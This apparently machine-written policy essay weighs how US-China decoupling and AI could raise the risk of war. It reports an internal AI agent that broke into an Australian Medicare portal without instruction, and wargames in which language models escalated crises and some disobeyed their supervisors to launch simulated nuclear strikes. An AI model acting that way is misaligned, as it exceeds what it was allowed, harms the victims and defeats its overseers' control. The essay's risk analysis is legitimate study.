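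Decoupling probably makes it slightly more likely that a government will mistake a criminal cyberattack for an attack by another state. Specialists who respond to break-ins exchange technical evidence across borders, and that evidence can show that criminals were responsible. But in 2019 FIRST, their main international association, suspended Huawei because of American export controls. On the other hand, countries that use different software and networks are less likely to hurt each other by accident. In 2017 Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine through a popular accounting program, and the damage spread through shared networks to companies around the world, including some in Russia.

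### When an AI agent exceeds its instructions

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by itself, for example by searching websites and running programs. An agent can break into a foreign government's computers without being told to. The victim may then wrongly believe that the government of the agent's home country sent it.

The clearest case so far involved two allies. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent got into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved data that were not public. OpenAI had noticed the breach by August 12, during a review of billions of earlier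 runs. It emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on September 10, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done, then waited at least 29 more before telling Australia. It emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Earlier in September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's acting prime minister, who said Altman did not mention the incident. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports that officials in Canberra were furious about the delay.

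Australia responded with a task force, a review and plans for an AI safety law. As an American ally that shares intelligence with Washington, it had little reason to suspect a hostile operation, but China would have plenty of reason to suspect one.

Suppose the agent had entered a Chinese health insurance database on the same dates, and Chinese investigators had found the intrusion in July. They would have traced it to a company that supplies classified systems to the Pentagon. If they had asked Washington, American officials would have said truthfully that they knew nothing about it, because OpenAI didn't know either. In September OpenAI would have sent an email admitting the intrusion. To Beijing, it would have looked as if the Americans had lied in July, or had invented an accident once they knew they had been caught. OpenAI's assurance that it had found no evidence of access to personal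 records would not have helped much, since it would have relied on logs kept by the company under suspicion. If the Chinese army had been exercising near Taiwan that summer, some officers would probably have concluded that the Americans were preparing for war.

An incident channel would have helped only after OpenAI knew about the incident. The company would have needed better monitoring to shorten the first 54 days. The same problem would arise in reverse if a Chinese company's agent broke into an American hospital, and the company might wait even longer to admit it if it feared its own regulators.

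*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives some idea of how an accident can affect a crisis. In its simulation, language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The program occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because an accident escalated a move that was already extreme.

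Decoupling didn't cause the delay in the Medicare case, since Australia and the United States are close allies. It would matter afterward, when Chinese officials have to decide whether to believe the explanation. Those who know and trust someone on OpenAI's security team could ask awkward questions in private, but those who know the company only as a Pentagon supplier would find an innocent explanation harder to accept.

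### Fear of an unbeatable lead

Officials in Beijing might come to believe that an American company was months away from superintelligence, and that Washington would use it to dictate terms to China. They might then consider wrecking the project before it succeeded. But the company might be years away, the technology might bring less power than they expected, or Washington might have no such plans. The officials could also be wrong to think that a conflict would stay limited after an attack on a data center.

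*Superintelligence Strategy*, by three Americans (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), proposes turning this fear into a source of stability. It argues that no great power will let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of it and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and because every state knows this, none would try to build superintelligence alone. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Eric Schmidt is the former Google chief executive who misjudged China's progress in 2024, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI when the paper was published.

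They describe a ladder of possible attacks that starts with spying and secret sabotage of training runs, then moves up to open cyberattacks on data centers and power plants, missile strikes on the same targets, and finally wider war. They think cyberattacks would usually be enough.

The standoff can hold only under demanding conditions. Each side has to see enough of the other's projects to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from a data center that runs chatbots. Neither can put its project beyond the other's reach, for example in a deep bunker. Both have to understand the escalation ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes the sabotage of one training run for the start of a general war. Hendrycks and colleagues also want data centers built far from cities and chips kept away from reckless governments. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise says that such a regime is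 stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and is sufficiently able to sabotage it.

The United States has no public policy on how it would respond to theft or sabotage of its AI systems. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes this as a significant gap and calls for such a policy. Without one, a Chinese planner has to guess whether an attack on a training run would lead to sanctions or military strikes.

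Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tried to estimate whether the threat would work. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a probability:

- China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence (70%).
- China would then delay American development by at least six months through sabotage or other attacks (60%).
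- The United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. They are one person's judgments, and lowering each by ten percentage points would give 15%, while raising each by ten would give 39%. For assessing the risk of war, the 25% matters less than the 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. The United States might then move its work to better-protected sites, or it might retaliate.

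The most common criticism is that there is no clear line to cross. Computing power grows a little every month, so a commercial project would not become a mortal threat on any particular day. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, which does much of its research for the Pentagon, adds that the threat of sabotage is hard to believe and the intelligence behind it unreliable (Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). Supporters can answer that vague threats also deter. For example, NATO has never said exactly what a Russian drone must do before its members shoot it down, which probably makes Russia more careful.

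Sullivan argues in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that algorithms are much harder to verify than weapons such as drones, which are visible. A state could therefore attack an AI project that was never dangerous. Better security might make this worse. According to *Against racing to AGI*, if companies learned to stop both hackers and secret saboteurs, a state could carry out a threat against a rival's AI project only with missiles. Delaney notes that people who favor a standoff based on such threats might therefore want American laboratories to stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that China could keep watching them. Few senators would vote for that after the Nvidia affair.

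A more extreme possibility is that a state would start a war over AI. A leader who did this would probably have to expect a large and lasting shift in power, believe that an attack could prevent it, and doubt that any agreement would protect the country. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms, but relatively higher if a state already had a monopoly on AGI and wanted to keep it than if a state wanted to stop a rival from getting one. Much of the debate about sabotage is about what China would do if it were falling behind, but their assessment suggests a greater risk from a state that is ahead and wants to keep its lead.

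Uncertainty could push leaders to attack because they imagine the worst, or to hold back because they can't tell how large or how close the danger is, as an abstract republished in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* explains. According to the newsletter Import AI, this implies that informing leaders about the power of advanced AI could make them more inclined to attack. If so, accurate beliefs about AI, as well as false ones, might lead to a preventive war.

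The historical precedents are mixed. In the early 1960s, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program, but they never attacked, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. In 2003, the United States invaded Iraq because of weapons programs that turned out not to exist. A great power can therefore go to war on bad intelligence, at least against a much weaker country. China now has hundreds of nuclear warheads, so Iraq is a poor comparison.

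Decoupling feeds the fear of falling behind in AI. A Chinese government that expects to catch up quickly has no reason to attack, but American chip controls are meant to make catching up harder. Decoupling also makes it harder for each side to see the other's progress. When Chinese companies bought most of their AI chips from Nvidia, Washington could estimate their computing power partly from sales. Huawei's output will be harder to count. But companies also hide their best work from domestic competitors, so closer ties would remove only part of the uncertainty.

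Some researchers would rather reduce what a country could lose by coming second. Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's breakthrough by making its AI industry sturdier and developing ways to counter AI-enabled forces. A government that expects to survive a rival's success has less reason to strike first. These preparations would also work without good information about the rival, so they suit a decoupled world better than Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does.

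### Machine advice and the time for doubt

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. In a crisis today, the danger would again be that someone wrongly believes an attack is coming because a machine has detected one, and AI could leave that person less time to question the warning.

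Armies want AI because it saves time. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), American commanders in the 2026 war against Iran used the Maven targeting system to get information within minutes that had once taken hours or days. In an earlier test, 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting unit of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Sullivan worries that shorter decision times will make it easier for such systems to start or widen a conflict by accident.

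People can also trust machines too little. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, although the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

Kahn and colleagues tested for both errors in 2025 by asking 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. An AI system or a human analyst then offered advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same exercise in 2022. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. They also paid more attention to whether their adviser had been extensively tested than to whether it was a machine.

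The researchers think military training may help officers trust AI to the right degree. A simpler explanation for some of the difference is that the civilians had more reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, they identified 52% of the planes correctly, which is hardly better than guessing, while the cadets identified 77%. The cadets also knew that nobody would die if they were wrong.

Several groups have studied what language models would advise in a military crisis, and the early results were alarming. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), models and 214 national security experts played out a crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of 21 possible actions, but in some versions of the simulation the models were more aggressive than the experts. In another experiment that year, all five models tested tended to escalate. A 2025 successor found similar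 problems in 12 newer models, some of which disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026)).

Payne's simulation used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Across 21 games and 329 turns, both sides made nuclear threats or other nuclear displays in 95% of games. Claude used at least battlefield nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight available moves that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

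The largest recent test, reported in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much lower rates. It gave eight American and Chinese models 76 crisis scenarios in many versions, each with five possible responses. Depending on the model, the models chose a nuclear threat in 8 to 22% of answers and the use of nuclear weapons in under 2%.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Payne's results are per game, and games averaged about 16 turns, with two players moving each turn. If each player had a 10% chance of making a nuclear threat on every turn, about 97% of games would contain at least one. A model that seldom recommends a threat can therefore still make one in nearly every long crisis. The difference in nuclear use is too large to explain this way, and probably has more to do with the design of Payne's game, in which models played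 to defeat an opponent.

Inconsistent answers from AI models may be a bigger problem than aggressive ones. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and in the crisis scenarios all five answers matched only 43% of the time. On 24% of these questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, and in 10% when advising the United States. The researchers caution that this gap may reflect real differences in strategy. They had no human answers to compare with, and their multiple-choice format left out ordinary diplomatic moves such as asking for more information.

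AI models don't consistently look worse than people when the two are compared. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with American graduate students in four simulations, one of them about the United States, China and Taiwan. The models' choices matched the students' 25 to 54% of the time in the first round and 16 to 33% in the second, depending on the model. Both groups took harsher actions as the crisis went on. *Artificial Instinct*, from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes a simulated Taiwan conflict in which the humans kept escalating while the AI played defensively. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, by the wargamers League and Dawson (2026), says nobody knows what causes AI escalation.

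Wargames are better at revealing dangers than at estimating how likely they are. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game shocked its participants and helped turn American policy away from the idea that anyone could control a nuclear war once it had begun. But nobody could calculate the probability of nuclear war from that one game, or from Payne's 21 games.

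Decoupling has little to do with this danger, because armies want faster decisions whether or not their countries share researchers. If they believe a rival is racing ahead, they could install AI systems before testing them properly. Separate industries might also leave each side ignorant of how the other's AI systems behave, though many Chinese models are open to testing. Jensen and colleagues found no national pattern, and the models most and least inclined to choose nuclear options were both Chinese. However, neither side can test the versions that the other's army has modified for its own use.

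### Why Taiwan matters more

Misjudgments about AI may seem minor next to the reasons the United States and China might fight. Beijing has not ruled out taking Taiwan by force. Washington has a treaty to defend Japan, whose nearest islands are about 70 miles from Taiwan. Both countries have nuclear weapons. The Taiwan crises of the 1950s and 1990s happened without AI, and misjudgment in the next one need not involve it either. In a 2026 exercise run by the Schar Strategic Gaming Project at George Mason University, the team playing China was too confident that the United States and Japan would back down, and it kept escalating until they retaliated. Knowing more about their AI would not have corrected that mistake.

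AI seems far more likely to worsen a crisis over Taiwan than to start a war by itself, because an unexplained intrusion or a hurried recommendation is most dangerous when forces are already on alert. Delaney notes that Chinese attacks on American data centers would seem more plausible once fighting over Taiwan had begun. Nuclear weapons limit what a lead in AI can achieve. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable every Chinese warhead, and if Beijing agrees, it has less reason to panic about falling behind.

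Some invented numbers illustrate how misjudgments about AI could raise the risk of war. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a serious military crisis over Taiwan in any year, and a 10% chance that such a crisis becomes a war. The yearly risk of war is then 0.5%. If misjudgments about AI raise the chance that a crisis becomes a war from 10% to 12%, the yearly risk becomes 0.6%. Decoupling would cause only some of that increase, because AI agents would misbehave and armies would use AI even if the two countries were on good terms. If decoupling caused a third of the increase, it would add about a 1 in 3,000 chance of war each year. A war between nuclear powers could kill millions of people, so even a risk of that size would justify cheap precautions, but it would not settle a dispute over chip policy.

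The real figure could be a good deal higher, and the record is too short to rule that out. AI agents that can break into government systems have existed for perhaps two years. If they had a 20% chance of causing a military crisis each year, there would still be a 64% chance of seeing none in two years. The estimate would also have to rise if leaders in either capital became convinced that superintelligence was close and that whoever had it first would rule the rest, because they would then have a reason to fight that had nothing to do with Taiwan.
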